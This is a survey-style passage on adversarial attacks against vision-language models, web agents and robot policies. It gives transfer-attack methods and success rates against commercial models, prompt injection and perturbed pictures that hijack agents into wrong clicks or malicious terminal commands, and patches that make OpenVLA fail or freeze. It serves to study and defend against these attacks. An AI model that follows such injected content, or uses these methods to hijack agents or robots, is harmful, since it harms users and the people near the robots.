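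Inkawhich and colleagues measured how the choice of surrogates affects transfer, using their label-free attack with a perturbation budget of 16/255 on a pool of CLIP models classifying pet breeds. Images computed on OpenAI's ViT-B/32 left the other models with an average accuracy of 49.9%. The best single surrogate, a ViT-H/14, lowered the average to 16.4%, and adding a second CLIP encoder lowered it to 7.9%. Adding DINOv2, which was trained without text, lowered it to 4.0%, although every target was a CLIP model. The attack transferred less well to a target with a different architecture, ConvNeXt, than to one with a vision transformer. When the attacker had the target's weights, about half the budget often reduced accuracy by as much.

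### The first targeted transfers to vision-language models

Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, were the first to show that adversarial images made with public encoders can steer models that answer in text. They tested only open models so that others could reproduce the results, but used only the models' answers, as if the models were closed. They altered ImageNet photographs by up to 8/255, with a random COCO caption as the target for each.

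Zhao and colleagues compared two ways to aim the attack. One raised the cosine between the embeddings of the altered image and the target caption. The other generated a picture from the caption and matched the altered image's embedding to that of the picture. On the surrogate, CLIP ViT-B/32, images aimed at the caption reached a cosine of 0.57 with it, while the generated picture scored 0.31. Yet the images aimed at the caption transferred worse to every target model. Zhao and colleagues suspect overfitting to the surrogate. A cosine of 0.57 is far above the roughly 0.3 that a real photograph reaches with its own caption, and there is little reason to expect different encoders to embed images similarly in a region without photographs.

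Each model was asked what the image contained. Its score is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of its answer and the target caption, averaged over five CLIP text encoders. The last column shows the scores after the transferred image was refined with queries to the target model, using 100 queries for each gradient estimate.

| Target model | Unaltered photograph | Transfer only | Transfer and queries |
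|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 0.450 | 0.755 | 0.846 |
| UniDiffuser | 0.402 | 0.700 | 0.743 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.452 | 0.543 | 0.638 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.417 | 0.522 | 0.614 |
| Img2Prompt | 0.461 | 0.476 | 0.791 |
| LLaVA | 0.388 | 0.400 | 0.542 |

Unrelated sentences score about 0.4 on this scale, so transfer alone hardly affected LLaVA, even though its encoder is a CLIP model. The scores are average similarities, so they don't show how many images fooled the model. Queries strengthened the attack on every model, but a company running a closed model could notice or block hundreds of near-identical uploads.

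### One perturbation for many images and models

The attacks above compute a new perturbation for each photograph. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that an attacker can add to any image. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, looked for one that also works across datasets, models and tasks. Their basic version lowers the similarity between altered and original embeddings, averaged over ImageNet images $x$ and over a set of surrogates:

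$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_x\ \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\cos\big(f_i(x+\delta),\,f_i(x)\big).$$

The perturbation budget was 12/255, and the surrogates came from pools of 16, 32 or 64 CLIP encoders. Computing gradients through the whole pool at every step would be slow, so the algorithm picks 4, 8 or 16 encoders, depending on the pool's size. It favors encoders that the current pattern has not yet fooled and gives a bonus to those it has seldom picked. In these experiments, a test counts as black-box only if the target encoder is not in the pool.

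Huang and colleagues report that a single universal adversarial pattern disrupted zero-shot classification and image-text retrieval in CLIP encoders, as well as captioning and question answering in vision-language models, and that it clearly outperformed earlier universal attacks. Transfer improved as the pool of surrogate encoders grew, even when the attack used only one surrogate per step. The rule for picking surrogates was not the main reason for the attack's success. These results suggest that the variety of encoders in the pool matters more than how many the attack uses at once.

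### M-Attack on commercial models

*A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applied embedding matching to commercial models, and its subtitle claims a success rate of over 90% against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. The method, M-Attack, uses three public CLIP encoders. Its one addition is to match a random crop of the altered image, instead of the whole image, with the target photograph at each step. The perturbation then has to carry recognizable details of the target in many overlapping regions. Matching whole images gave the highest similarity on the public encoders and the lowest success on the commercial models, which agrees with what Zhao and colleagues had seen when they used captions as targets.

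Researchers altered 100 photographs from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks. An attack counted as successful if the model's description of the altered image was similar enough to its description of the target photograph.

| Budget | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 26% | 11% | 1% |
| 8/255 | 82% | 46% | 5% |
| 16/255 | 95% | 78% | 29% |

White-box attacks at 4/255 forced LLaVA to output an exact sentence in every trial, but transfer attacks at that budget rarely produced even a description roughly similar to the target. Changes of 16/255 are not imperceptible in the usual sense, since Schlarmann and colleagues thought an attentive user might notice changes of 4/255. M-Attack's average change was about 8/255 because it does not use the full budget everywhere.

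Models that reason in text before answering were no safer. At 16/255, the attack succeeded on 94% of images against o1 and 81% against Gemini 2.0's reasoning version. Against Claude 3.7, it succeeded on 37% without extended reasoning and 35% with it. Li and colleagues suggest that the reasoning and ordinary versions have similar vision components. If so, the reasoning starts from an image representation that the attack has already corrupted.

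### How the scoring affects the success rates

Li and colleagues had the same commercial model describe the altered image and the target photograph. A GPT model then rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and any rating above 0.3 counted as a success. The rating instructions define 0.3 to 0.5 as "related but not highly similar", meaning the same general theme, and require a shared subject only from 0.5 upward. If the target shows a child eating cake and the model describes the altered image as a family at dinner, the attack might count as a success.

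Li and colleagues also ran the attack on 1,000 images and reported the success rate for different thresholds.

| Threshold | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 86.8% | 76.3% | 19.4% |
| 0.5 | 61.4% | 44.4% | 5.5% |
| 0.7 | 39.9% | 28.4% | 3.1% |
| 0.9 | 5.6% | 2.2% | 0.5% |

The figure of over 90% therefore depends on both the small sample and the loose threshold. With 1,000 images, the success rate against GPT-4o is below 90% even at a threshold of 0.3, and a quarter of the images count as successes at 0.3 but not at 0.5. For Claude, nearly three quarters of the successes at 0.3 no longer count at 0.5.

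Several weaker attacks scored between 0% and 2% at the 0.3 threshold, so the judge seldom passes descriptions of unrelated pictures. A second measure used keywords that people had written for each target photograph. GPT-4o matched the keywords to the description, and the researchers checked a fifth of the results by hand. The attack usually conveys the main subject but seldom the whole scene. GPT-4o's descriptions contained at least a quarter of the keywords for 82% of images, at least half for 54% and all of them for 13%.

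### FOA-Attack and a stricter threshold

*Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment* (Jia, Gao and colleagues, 2025) kept the three surrogates and the budget of 16/255 and raised the threshold to 0.5. Earlier attacks matched only the class token. The paper's attack, FOA-Attack, also groups each image's patch vectors into a few clusters and matches the altered image's clusters with the target's. It does this with optimal transport, which pairs two sets of points so that the total distance between them is smallest. It also gives more weight to surrogates whose loss is falling slowly. The rates below come from 1,000 images, each with a randomly chosen COCO photograph as its target.

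| Model | M-Attack | FOA-Attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.3% | 75.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 60.8% | 77.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 44.8% | 53.4% |
| Claude 3.5 | 6.0% | 11.9% |
| Claude 3.7 | 8.9% | 15.8% |

Part of FOA-Attack's lead comes from rerunning failed attacks with more clusters. On 100 images, M-Attack succeeded against GPT-4o 73% of the time. FOA-Attack reached 76% with one cluster setting, 81% after rerunning the failures with a second, and 84% after four, while the computing time rose from 113 to 410 minutes. Jia and colleagues used two settings for their main results. A fairer comparison would give M-Attack a second attempt too.

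The two papers also report different results for older attacks. Li and colleagues measured a 2% success rate on GPT-4o for the 2023 method of Zhao and colleagues, using the largest of the three surrogates. Jia and colleagues report 39.7% for what looks like the same set-up, with a stricter threshold. The two groups probably implemented the method differently. M-Attack's advance over it is about 21 points in Jia and colleagues' results and much larger in Li and colleagues'.

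### Different encoders, preprocessing and filters

Closed models might resist transfer because their encoders differ from CLIP, because they resize or compress uploads, or because filters reject suspicious images. Some evidence supports this. *MAA* (2025), which tested a transfer attack on two open vision-language models, MiniGPT-4 and Llama 3.2, describes better performance on large models as "an open challenge". In tests by Jia and colleagues, FOA-Attack succeeded on 79.6% of images with LLaVA-1.5, which uses a CLIP encoder, and on 35.3% with the larger version of Google's Gemma 3, which does not. But it succeeded on 70.7% with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which also has its own encoder rather than a CLIP model.

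The commercial models also differ in which surrogates work on them. When Li and colleagues left out one of their three encoders, the attack's success rate fell from 26% to 3% against Claude 3.5, but only from 95% to 91% against GPT-4o. Leaving out a different one instead cut success against GPT-4o to 66%. This fits the idea that transfer depends on how much an encoder resembles the target's. A company could therefore lose its protection if attackers found a surrogate closer to its own encoder.

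Resizing and filtering are a weaker objection to these results because the researchers sent their images to the commercial services, so the measured rates already include whatever processing the companies applied at the time. Random cropping during the attack probably also makes the perturbation less sensitive to resizing. However, the target photographs were mostly harmless everyday scenes, which a filter for harmful content would not be designed to stop. Filters can have some effect. Li and colleagues cite an earlier attack on Google's Bard that succeeded on 22% of images, while Bard rejected 5%. Failed attacks can also leave traces in a model's descriptions. Gemini 2.0 used vague terms such as "blurry" or "abstract" in between 45% and 76% of the failures of three earlier attacks.

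Claude's low attack success rates could come from its encoder, its preprocessing or its training against adversarial images, and outside tests can't separate these causes. Making an encoder robust can weaken transfer, as replacing LLaVA's encoder with FARE-4 did, at least while the attacker doesn't know about the replacement.

None of these tests covers a model released in 2026. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (June 2026) still tests on the closed models GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5. It generates its adversarial images using ALBEF, an older vision-language model, and aims only to make captions wrong, so its success rates can't be compared with those of M-Attack or FOA-Attack.

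## Web agents that read screenshots

A web agent uses a vision-language model to click and type in a browser on a user's behalf, so a misread image can lead to a wrong action as well as a wrong answer. The agent may put the wrong product in the cart or post a comment the user never asked for. In tests on shopping, classifieds and forum sites, attackers who altered one picture on a page made an agent built on GPT-4V carry out their goal in 67% of tasks. Attackers limited to public CLIP encoders succeeded only 10% of the time against an agent built on GPT-4o that saw nothing but the screenshot. Later attacks that use the weights of the agent's own model often succeed more than 90% of the time, but researchers have run them only on open models.

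### One altered picture on a page

*Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (Wu, Shah and colleagues, 2024) introduces VWA-Adv, a set of 200 adversarial tasks built on *VisualWebArena* (2024), a benchmark of realistic web tasks that depend on images. The user is honest and asks for something ordinary, such as finding a motorcycle for sale. The attacker is another user of the site, such as a seller, who controls only their own listing. The attacker may alter one picture, which fills less than 5% of the screenshot, by up to 16/256 per color value.

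In "illusioning", the attacker tries to make the agent get a fact about the item wrong, such as its color, price or seller's email address. In "goal misdirection", the aim is to make the agent do something the user didn't ask for, such as adding the item to the cart or leaving a positive comment instead of a negative one. An attack counts as a success only if a script confirms, from the site's final state or the agent's answer, that the goal was reached.

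Wu and colleagues kept only tasks that the best agent of the time could solve without an attack, and they started each run on the page with the altered picture. The success rates therefore describe agents already on that page and don't measure how often an agent would reach it.

### Attacking the captioner or the agent's own vision

Agents in this benchmark often use a separate captioning model to describe each picture in words. The policy model, which is the large language model that chooses the actions, reads these captions together with the screenshot. The captioner is open, so an attacker can use PGD to make it output a chosen text, as in the targeted attacks on LLaVA. The text doesn't have to describe a picture. In one attack, the captioner exactly reproduced an instruction to recommend a particular motorcycle regardless of the user's other requirements.

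Without an open captioner, the attacker has to rely on transfer from public encoders to the closed model. Wu and colleagues used four CLIP encoders and pushed the image toward a short description $z$, such as "a white cellphone", and away from a description $z^-$ of what it really shows:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \sum_{i=1}^{4}\Big[\cos\big(f_i(x+\delta),g_i(z)\big)-\cos\big(f_i(x+\delta),g_i(z^-)\big)\Big],$$

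where $f_i$ and $g_i$ are the image and text encoders of the $i$-th CLIP model. This attack can work on an agent whose policy model writes its own captions, or on one that sees only the screenshot.

| What the attacker changes | Agent | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Picture, computed on the open captioner | GPT-4V with the captioner | 67% |
| Picture, computed on the open captioner | GPT-4o with the captioner | 31% |
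| Picture, computed on four CLIP encoders | GPT-4o with its own captions | 19% |
| Picture, computed on four CLIP encoders | GPT-4o with the screenshot only | 10% |
| Visible text in the listing | GPT-4o | 40% |

The captioner attack does better than the CLIP attack because it lets the attacker send text to the policy model. The caption contained the attacker's text in 92% of cases. The CLIP attack can only change what the image seems to show, and it has to do so on a model the attacker can't inspect. GPT-4o's own captions served the attacker's goal in 38% of cases.

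Screenshots also make the attack harder, because the attacker optimizes the picture alone but the model sees it as a small part of a page, next to text that describes the real item. Wu and colleagues tested both factors by placing one altered picture and three ordinary ones on a blank background and asking the model to pick the first picture that fit the attacker's description.

| Picture size / screenshot size, in pixels | No other text | Text describes the real picture |
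|---|---|---|
| 128 / 2048 | 29% | 13% |
| 256 / 2048 | 40% | 33% |
| 128 / 512 | 45% | 22% |
| 256 / 512 | 55% | 38% |

Without text, attacks succeed more often when the picture fills more of the screenshot. Text that describes the real picture lowers the success rate at every size, most of all for smaller pictures. A phone screen showing one large photograph would therefore probably be easier to attack than a crowded web page.

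The attack also depended on details that limit overfitting to the CLIP models. With all four encoders, 71% of the altered pictures made GPT-4V write the target caption when it saw the picture alone. The rate was 9% to 31% with only one encoder and 46% without the negative description. Optimizing at a width of 180 pixels worked better than at higher resolutions, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the attack having fewer values that can overfit to the surrogate models.

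### Visible instructions

The 40% in the table for visible text came from prompt injection, in which the attacker writes instructions into the listing and the agent follows them instead of the user's request. This needs no gradients and no weakness in the vision encoder, because the model reads the words correctly but treats untrusted text as a command. Instructions in a pop-up or in legible writing on a picture work the same way, and a person looking at the page can see them.

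Invisible perturbations exploit an error in perception. With the CLIP attack, the agent may be following the user's request but choose a black phone because the picture looks white to it. Training a model to ignore instructions from web pages wouldn't fix this. The captioner attack combines a perceptual error with an injected instruction, since an invisible change to the pixels makes the captioner write the instruction.

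Text isn't always the stronger attack. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested instructions added to listings on agents built on open models, which clicked the attacker's item in only 5% to 10% of cases. This doesn't contradict the VWA-Adv result, because the models, the wording and the goal all differed.

### Evaluators and tree search

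An agent often has more parts than a captioner and a policy model. Wu and colleagues treat it as a graph in which each part passes its output to the next, and give each connection $e$ a weight

$$\lambda(e)=\mathbb{E}_{c\sim p_e}\big[\mathrm{AdvIn}(c)\big].$$

Here $c$ is what passes along the connection, and $\mathrm{AdvIn}(c)$ is the highest success rate the attacker could reach from $c$ if no later part were attacked. The weight is 0.92 for the captioner's output, because a policy model that always followed the captions would reach the attacker's goal in 92% of tasks. It is 0.31 for GPT-4o's actions, so the policy model stops about two thirds of the attacks that get through the captioner.

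The next experiment added an evaluator, which reviews the agent's whole attempt and decides whether it met the user's request. If the evaluator rejects the attempt, it writes a comment and the agent tries once more. Attacks succeeded on the first attempt in 31% of cases. When the evaluator received clean captions, it accepted 18 of those 31 percentage points. Second attempts added another 7 points, for a total attack success rate of 25%.

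The evaluator would normally see the attacker's caption too. When it did, it accepted first attempts in which the attack had succeeded, which made up 21 percentage points of the attack success rate. It also wrote comments that steered the agent toward the attacker's goal in 6% of tasks. The total attack success rate rose to 36%, higher than with no evaluator.

Tree search gave a similar result. In this method, the policy model proposes several actions, and a second model, the value function, scores them to determine which one the agent takes.

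| Parts that receive the attacker's caption | Evaluator | Value function |
|---|---|---|
| Policy model only | 25% | 26% |
| Policy model and added part | 36% | 38% |
| Added part only | 8% | 8% |

The agent without either part has a rate of 31%. With 200 tasks, a rise from 31% to 36% is ten tasks, which is modest evidence that these parts make an attacked agent worse than the simple one. The gap between clean and attacked versions of the same part is larger, at 11 and 12 points. In the last row, the attacker reached the goal in 8% of tasks even though the policy model saw only clean captions. An evaluator can reject a correct attempt and suggest a wrong one, and a value function can give a high score to an unlikely action that the search happened to consider.

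### Prompts, paraphrases and consistency checks

Wu and colleagues tested defenses on the GPT-4o agent under the captioner attack. Telling the model to trust the picture over its caption and to ignore instructions on the page didn't lower the attack's 31% success rate, and neither did telling it to stop as soon as it noticed a conflict. Having GPT-4o paraphrase the untrusted text lowered the rate to 27.5%.

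A consistency check did much better. The policy model captions each picture separately and replaces the supplied caption if the two disagree, which cut the captioner attack's success rate to nearly zero. But 70% of the pages had more than ten pictures, so the check requires many extra model calls. An attacker who knows about the check can also switch to the CLIP attack, which corrupted 38% of GPT-4o's own captions. Wu and colleagues therefore put the upper bound for a determined attacker at 38%, though a stronger transfer attack could raise it.

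The researchers suspect that GPT-4o's attack success rate is lower than GPT-4V's (31% against 67%) because of instruction hierarchy, a training method that teaches a model to give the user's instructions priority over text from untrusted sources. This is a guess, since GPT-4o is a closed model and differs from GPT-4V in other ways. Across the tested models, which also included Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus, agents that completed more ordinary tasks were generally also easier to hijack, but GPT-4o combined high performance on ordinary tasks with a low attack success rate.

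### Attacks on the agent's own model

Later studies assume a stronger attacker, who has the weights of the vision-language model that runs the agent. In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) altered part of a desktop wallpaper or a social media post to attack agents that control a Windows computer. In *AgentHijack*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) put a picture on a technical web page to make the agent run terminal commands. Han and colleagues altered a single product or profile photograph, as in VWA-Adv.

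| Study | Where the picture appears | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aichberger and colleagues | about one seventh of the screen | the model outputs the exact malicious program | 100% with the most likely output, 75% to 90% with random sampling |
| Han and colleagues | one listing photograph | the browser clicks the attacker's listing | 91.9% |
| Liu and colleagues | a fixed area of 700 by 500 pixels | a file, setting or service has changed | 20.3% |

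#### Wallpapers and social media posts

Aichberger and colleagues optimized images so that agents built on Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision would output a complete program of 33 or 52 tokens that fills the computer's memory with junk or opens a pornographic site. An image optimized for one request and one screenshot always worked on that pair and often worked with other requests, but never on another screenshot. An image optimized over 12 requests and 12 screenshots together also worked on new combinations, at the rates in the table.

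An image optimized on three Llama models at once still failed on a fourth from the same series, so an attacker would need to know or guess which model the agent uses.

#### Choosing the attacker's listing

Web agents usually give each clickable element a label, and the model answers with something like "Click [21]". A program extracts the label and the browser clicks the matching element. On a shopping page, the label depends on where the site places the attacker's listing, so an image that always makes the model answer "21" may lead the agent to click another seller's product.

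The attack by Han and colleagues, called WebMirage, optimizes over many versions of the page:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{k,\mathbf{z}}\Big[-\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{j\in A}\log P\big(y^{k}_j\mid y^{k}_{<j},\,I_{k,\mathbf{z}}(x+\delta),\,q_k\big)\Big].$$

At each step, the attack draws a random position $k$ for the listing and random neighboring pictures $\mathbf{z}$, then rebuilds the screenshot $I$, the prompt with its list of labels $q_k$ and the correct target answer $y^k$. The set $A$ contains only the tokens that the agent's program keeps when it extracts the action. Han and colleagues found these tokens by analyzing the agent's code. Targeting only them shortened the average target from 88 tokens to 9.5 and raised the success rate from 70.4% to 91.9%.

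They tested four agent set-ups and six open models on 2,250 tasks, counting only tasks in which the agent would otherwise have chosen another listing. They replaced the pictures in their own browser, so no real site received an altered image. The 91.9% success rate is for page arrangements used to optimize the attack, but with new user requests. On new arrangements, success fell by 2 to 5 points on retail, accommodation and tutoring sites and by 5 to 8 points on home-service sites, where the rates were already lowest. Listings on home-service sites often have smaller thumbnails, which is consistent with the effect of picture size in the CLIP attack.

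On retail tasks, the average attack success rate was 73.2% at 8/255, 93.8% at 16/255 and 98.9% at 32/255. Han and colleagues didn't test budgets of 1/255 or 2/255, which are enough to ruin captions.

WebMirage transferred well between closely related models, with success rates of 81% to 94%, but reached only 4.5% to 23.8% across model families. Images computed on LLaVA-1.5 worked on OpenFlamingo in 23.8% of cases, although both models are built around CLIP. Target length may explain why WebMirage transferred between related models while transfer between Llama models failed. If each token had a 90% chance of being correct, a 33-token program would be complete in about 3% of attempts and a ten-token action in about 35%.

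Han and colleagues also ran Wu and colleagues' method on their own tasks and measured success rates of only 8.9% to 15.6%. This doesn't show that the original figures were too high, because the agents used different models and the goal was always a click on a particular listing. Two of the four set-ups also had no captioner, so Han and colleagues had to redirect the attack to the model's written reasoning.

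#### From output text to a changed computer

Liu and colleagues measured how much of an attack survives each stage of an agent. They optimized a separate picture for each of five open models, with a perturbation budget of about 32/255, and tested 15 malicious goals, such as copying a private key or stopping a service. Combining these goals with two web pages and four ordinary user tasks gave 120 cases per model, or 600 in all.

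The models produced the target command in 84.5% of cases. The agent's program recognized the intended action in 47.0%, and the computer's state changed as the attacker wanted in 20.3%. The first figure was measured on saved screenshots and the other two in live runs, so part of the drop from 84.5% to 47.0% may come from the browser cropping or compressing the page. Results also varied widely by model. The attack succeeded end to end in 55.8% of cases on Qwen3.5-4B but never on UI-TARS-1.5-7B, even though UI-TARS-1.5-7B produced the command every time.

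In one successful run, the agent opened a terminal, copied the file the attacker wanted and then returned to the user's task of installing a program. A user who looked only at the result might not notice the attack.

The picture worked only in the exact position Liu and colleagues had optimized it for. It produced the target command in 11 of 12 trials there and in none of 96 trials at eight shifted positions. This failure comes from how the picture was made and doesn't protect agents in general, since WebMirage tolerates movement by varying the position during optimization.

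### Defenses against the stronger attacks

Han and colleagues tested the consistency check from VWA-Adv against WebMirage, and the attack's success rate fell only from 91.9% to 90.5%. The check is designed to detect false captions, but WebMirage doesn't need one because it influences which listing the agent chooses. WebGuard, which is meant to flag risky actions before the agent takes them, had no effect. Clicking on a product is a normal step in shopping, and nothing about the click reveals that the agent chose the wrong one.

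Aichberger and colleagues suggest a verifier that sees only the user's request and the next action, so that no image can influence it. It would probably catch a terminal command during a shopping task. It would be less effective against a wrong click, because it can't see the page to tell which listing fits the request.

Altering every picture before the agents saw it weakened WebMirage but also lowered the agents' clean accuracy, which started at 100% because Han and colleagues had selected tasks that they could solve.

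| Defense | Clean accuracy | WebMirage success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 91.9% |
| JPEG compression at quality 75 | 89.3% | 75.2% |
| Slight blur | 100% | 82.5% |
| Random noise of up to 8/255 | 90.2% | 81.4% |
| Random noise of up to 16/255 | 58.5% | 45.7% |

The attacker hadn't prepared for the compression, blur or noise, and could probably regain some of the loss by including them in the optimization.

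Han and colleagues also replaced the labels with random six-character codes that changed at every step, so that an attacker could not design a fixed image to target the right label. On retail tasks, this cut the attack's success rate from 93.8% to 11.7%, but the agents' clean accuracy fell from 100% to 15.9%. The open models were poor at copying the codes. Training them to do so might restore accuracy but also make the attack work again.

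## Robot policies that act on camera images

Vision-language-action policies turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, so an altered image can make a robot move its arm to the wrong place. The most studied of these policies is OpenVLA, whose vision encoder combines SigLIP and DINOv2. In simulation, a colorful patch covering about 5% of the camera image makes OpenVLA fail nearly every task, even when the attacker computes the patch using only the encoder. Training the encoder on patched images restores much of the lost success and usually lowers success without an attack by only a few percentage points, but a new patch computed against the retrained encoder can undo much of the gain. Printed patches also make real robot arms fail at their tasks, though less reliably.

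### From a camera image to an arm movement

*OpenVLA* (2024) describes a seven-billion-parameter model trained on 970,000 recorded robot demonstrations. At each step it receives one 224 by 224 pixel image from a fixed camera. According to *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), SigLIP and DINOv2 each turn this image into 256 patch vectors, and the model joins the two vectors for each patch end to end. As in LLaVA, a projector passes the result to the language model, here Llama 2. *OpenVLA* reports that the encoder had to be trained further for good control, whereas LLaVA's was kept frozen. OpenVLA's encoder weights therefore differ from the public SigLIP and DINOv2 weights, but they are also public.

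An action consists of seven numbers, three for moving the gripper, three for rotating it, and one for opening or closing it. OpenVLA divides the usual range of each number into 256 bins and represents each bin with one of Llama 2's 256 least-used tokens. The language model outputs seven action tokens as it would output words, and a program converts them back into numbers. Forcing a particular movement is therefore the same kind of problem as forcing LLaVA to output a chosen sentence.

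OpenVLA produces about six actions per second on one high-end graphics card. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) lists OpenVLA's history length as one, so each action depends only on the current image and the instruction. The policy can't detect drift by comparing that image with earlier ones. If a patch on the table added 2 millimeters of leftward movement to every action and the policy didn't compensate, the gripper would be 12 centimeters off after ten seconds. Random errors of the same size would typically add up to about 1.5 centimeters over the same 60 steps, and the policy could correct them from the next image, whereas the patch would stay in view and distort that image too.

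### Patches aimed at the action tokens

Someone who can only put an object in the room can't change every pixel by 1/255. An adversarial patch changes a small area without any limit on the pixel values there. If $v$ is the camera image, $\delta$ the patch and $p$ a mask that equals 1 where the patch lies and 0 elsewhere, the policy sees

$$v\oplus\delta=(1-p)\odot v+p\odot\delta .$$

Most of these studies use a patch of 50 by 50 pixels, which covers 5% of the image. People can see it but may take it for a sticker.

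Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, computed such patches with full access to OpenVLA's weights. An ordinary attack raises the cross-entropy loss on the correct action token, which may only shift the action to a neighboring bin and hardly move the arm. Their first objective, UADA, tries to make the movement as wrong as possible:

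$$\min_{\delta}\ \sum_i\Big(\sum_{b=1}^{256}p_i(b)\,\frac{b}{256}-a_i^{\text{far}}\Big)^2 .$$

Here $p_i(b)$ is the probability that the policy assigns to bin $b$ for the $i$-th number of the action, and $a_i^{\text{far}}$ is whichever end of the range lies farther from the correct value. A second untargeted objective, UPA, uses the three position numbers together to turn the predicted movement away from the correct direction and increase the distance between the predicted and correct movements. The targeted attack, TMA, lowers the cross-entropy loss on a bin the attacker chooses.

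Wang, Han and colleagues tested two sets of adversarial patches in LIBERO, a simulator with four suites of ten manipulation tasks each. They computed the first set on an OpenVLA model trained for one LIBERO suite, and the second on the general OpenVLA model using photographs of real robots. They placed the patches where they covered neither the robot nor the objects, and ran each task 50 times. The table gives average failure rates over the four suites.

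| Patch | Computed on simulated images | Computed on real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| Random noise | 28.3% | 28.3% |
| UADA, three position numbers | 100% | 100% |
| UPA, three position numbers | 89.7% | 70.7% |
| TMA, three position numbers | 100% | 86.6% |

The ordinary cross-entropy attack also caused 99.5% failure with simulated images, so robot-specific objectives were hardly necessary in that setting. They mattered more when the attacker had only real photographs. With those, on the suite with varied objects, the robot-specific attack UADA caused 100% failure and the ordinary attack caused 56.4%.

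The target in the targeted attack was always zero, meaning no movement along the chosen axis, so the experiment doesn't show that an attacker can steer the gripper to a chosen place. An arm that can't move sideways will fail most tasks. Forcing one of the rotation values to zero caused only 67.6% failure, probably because many tasks don't need that rotation.

### Attacks on the encoder's output

UADA, UPA and TMA all send gradients through the whole policy. Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, removed that requirement with EDPA, an attack that needs only the encoders. Let $\mathbf{p}_i$ be the vector for image patch $i$ in the clean image and $\mathbf{p}'_i$ the vector for the same patch in the attacked one. The main part of the attack maximizes

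$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\cos(\mathbf{p}_i,\mathbf{p}'_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{j}\exp(\cos(\mathbf{p}_i,\mathbf{p}'_j)/\tau)} ,$$

so that each attacked vector stops resembling its clean counterpart. A smaller second part changes the cosines between the image vectors and the words of the instruction. The attacker doesn't need the correct actions, the language model's layers or any knowledge of the robot.

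Xu and colleagues tested OpenVLA and two policies that also use a camera on the robot's wrist, OpenVLA-OFT and π0. OpenVLA-OFT is a modified OpenVLA that outputs continuous movements and also reads the robot's joint sensors. Physical Intelligence's π0 had wrist-camera images in its pretraining data. The table gives average failure rates over the four LIBERO suites. In the last column, the attacker had access only to the general model from which developers had trained each LIBERO policy.

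| Policy | No patch | Random noise | EDPA | EDPA from the general model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 25.3% | 46.7% | 100% | 75.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 2.8% | 14.3% | 64.8% | 29.8% |
| π0 | 14.7% | 19.4% | 46.1% | 23.9% |

In the same tests, UADA and UPA each made OpenVLA fail 97.4% of the time, so an attacker gained nothing from access to the language model. The two newer policies were more resistant to the attacks, which Xu and colleagues attribute to their more varied camera views.

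π0's resistance depends on the patch. Wang, Li and Xu (2026), in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, computed patches on one LIBERO suite and tried them on all four. EDPA patches barely affected π0 on two of the suites, but a different attack, VLA-Hijack, cut its success from between 85% and 95% to between 8% and 40%. VLA-Hijack mainly suppresses the encoder's features for the robot arm.

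### What the encoder explains

As in LLaVA, an attack on the pixels can affect the policy only through the encoder's output. It is unclear whether these attacks succeed because the encoder represents the scene incorrectly or because the rest of the policy responds incorrectly to a reasonably accurate representation.

Wang, Han and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both noticed that some of their adversarial patches looked like the joints of a robot arm. An arm appears in nearly every training image, usually from a similar angle, so both groups suspect that the encoder has overfitted to its appearance. Wang, Li and Xu measured how closely each image patch's features matched those of a real arm, and found that a UADA patch produced strongly arm-like features at its own location.

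Pasting an ordinary picture of a second arm into the camera image cut OpenVLA's success rate from between 53% and 78% to between 1% and 7%. OpenVLA can fail this way even if its encoder represents both arms correctly, because it has no joint readings to compare with the image and so can't determine which arm it controls. Making the encoder resistant to pixel changes wouldn't solve that problem.

In another experiment, they added a penalty to UADA for changing the features of the real arm. With a strong enough penalty, the patch did no more harm than random noise. They conclude that disrupting the robot's features causes much of the damage. This evidence is direct because they changed the attack itself, but it covers only one attack on one suite. It also fits poorly with their feature maps, where UADA mostly changed the features at the patch and barely changed those in the rest of the image.

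### Making the robot stop

Perturbations too small to notice can make a policy do nothing. *FreezeVLA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) changes the whole camera image by up to 4/255 to make the policy output its "do nothing" or end-of-sequence token whatever the user asks. The attacker has the weights but doesn't know the instruction, so the attack alternates between two steps. It replaces words in 20 sample instructions with synonyms that make the policy less likely to freeze, then updates the image to freeze the policy on all of them.

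| Attack at 4/255 | OpenVLA | SpatialVLA | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 8.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD with one instruction | 17.0% | 20.1% | 2.5% |
| PGD with 20 varied instructions | 93.4% | 70.1% | 49.1% |
| FreezeVLA | 95.4% | 73.3% | 59.8% |

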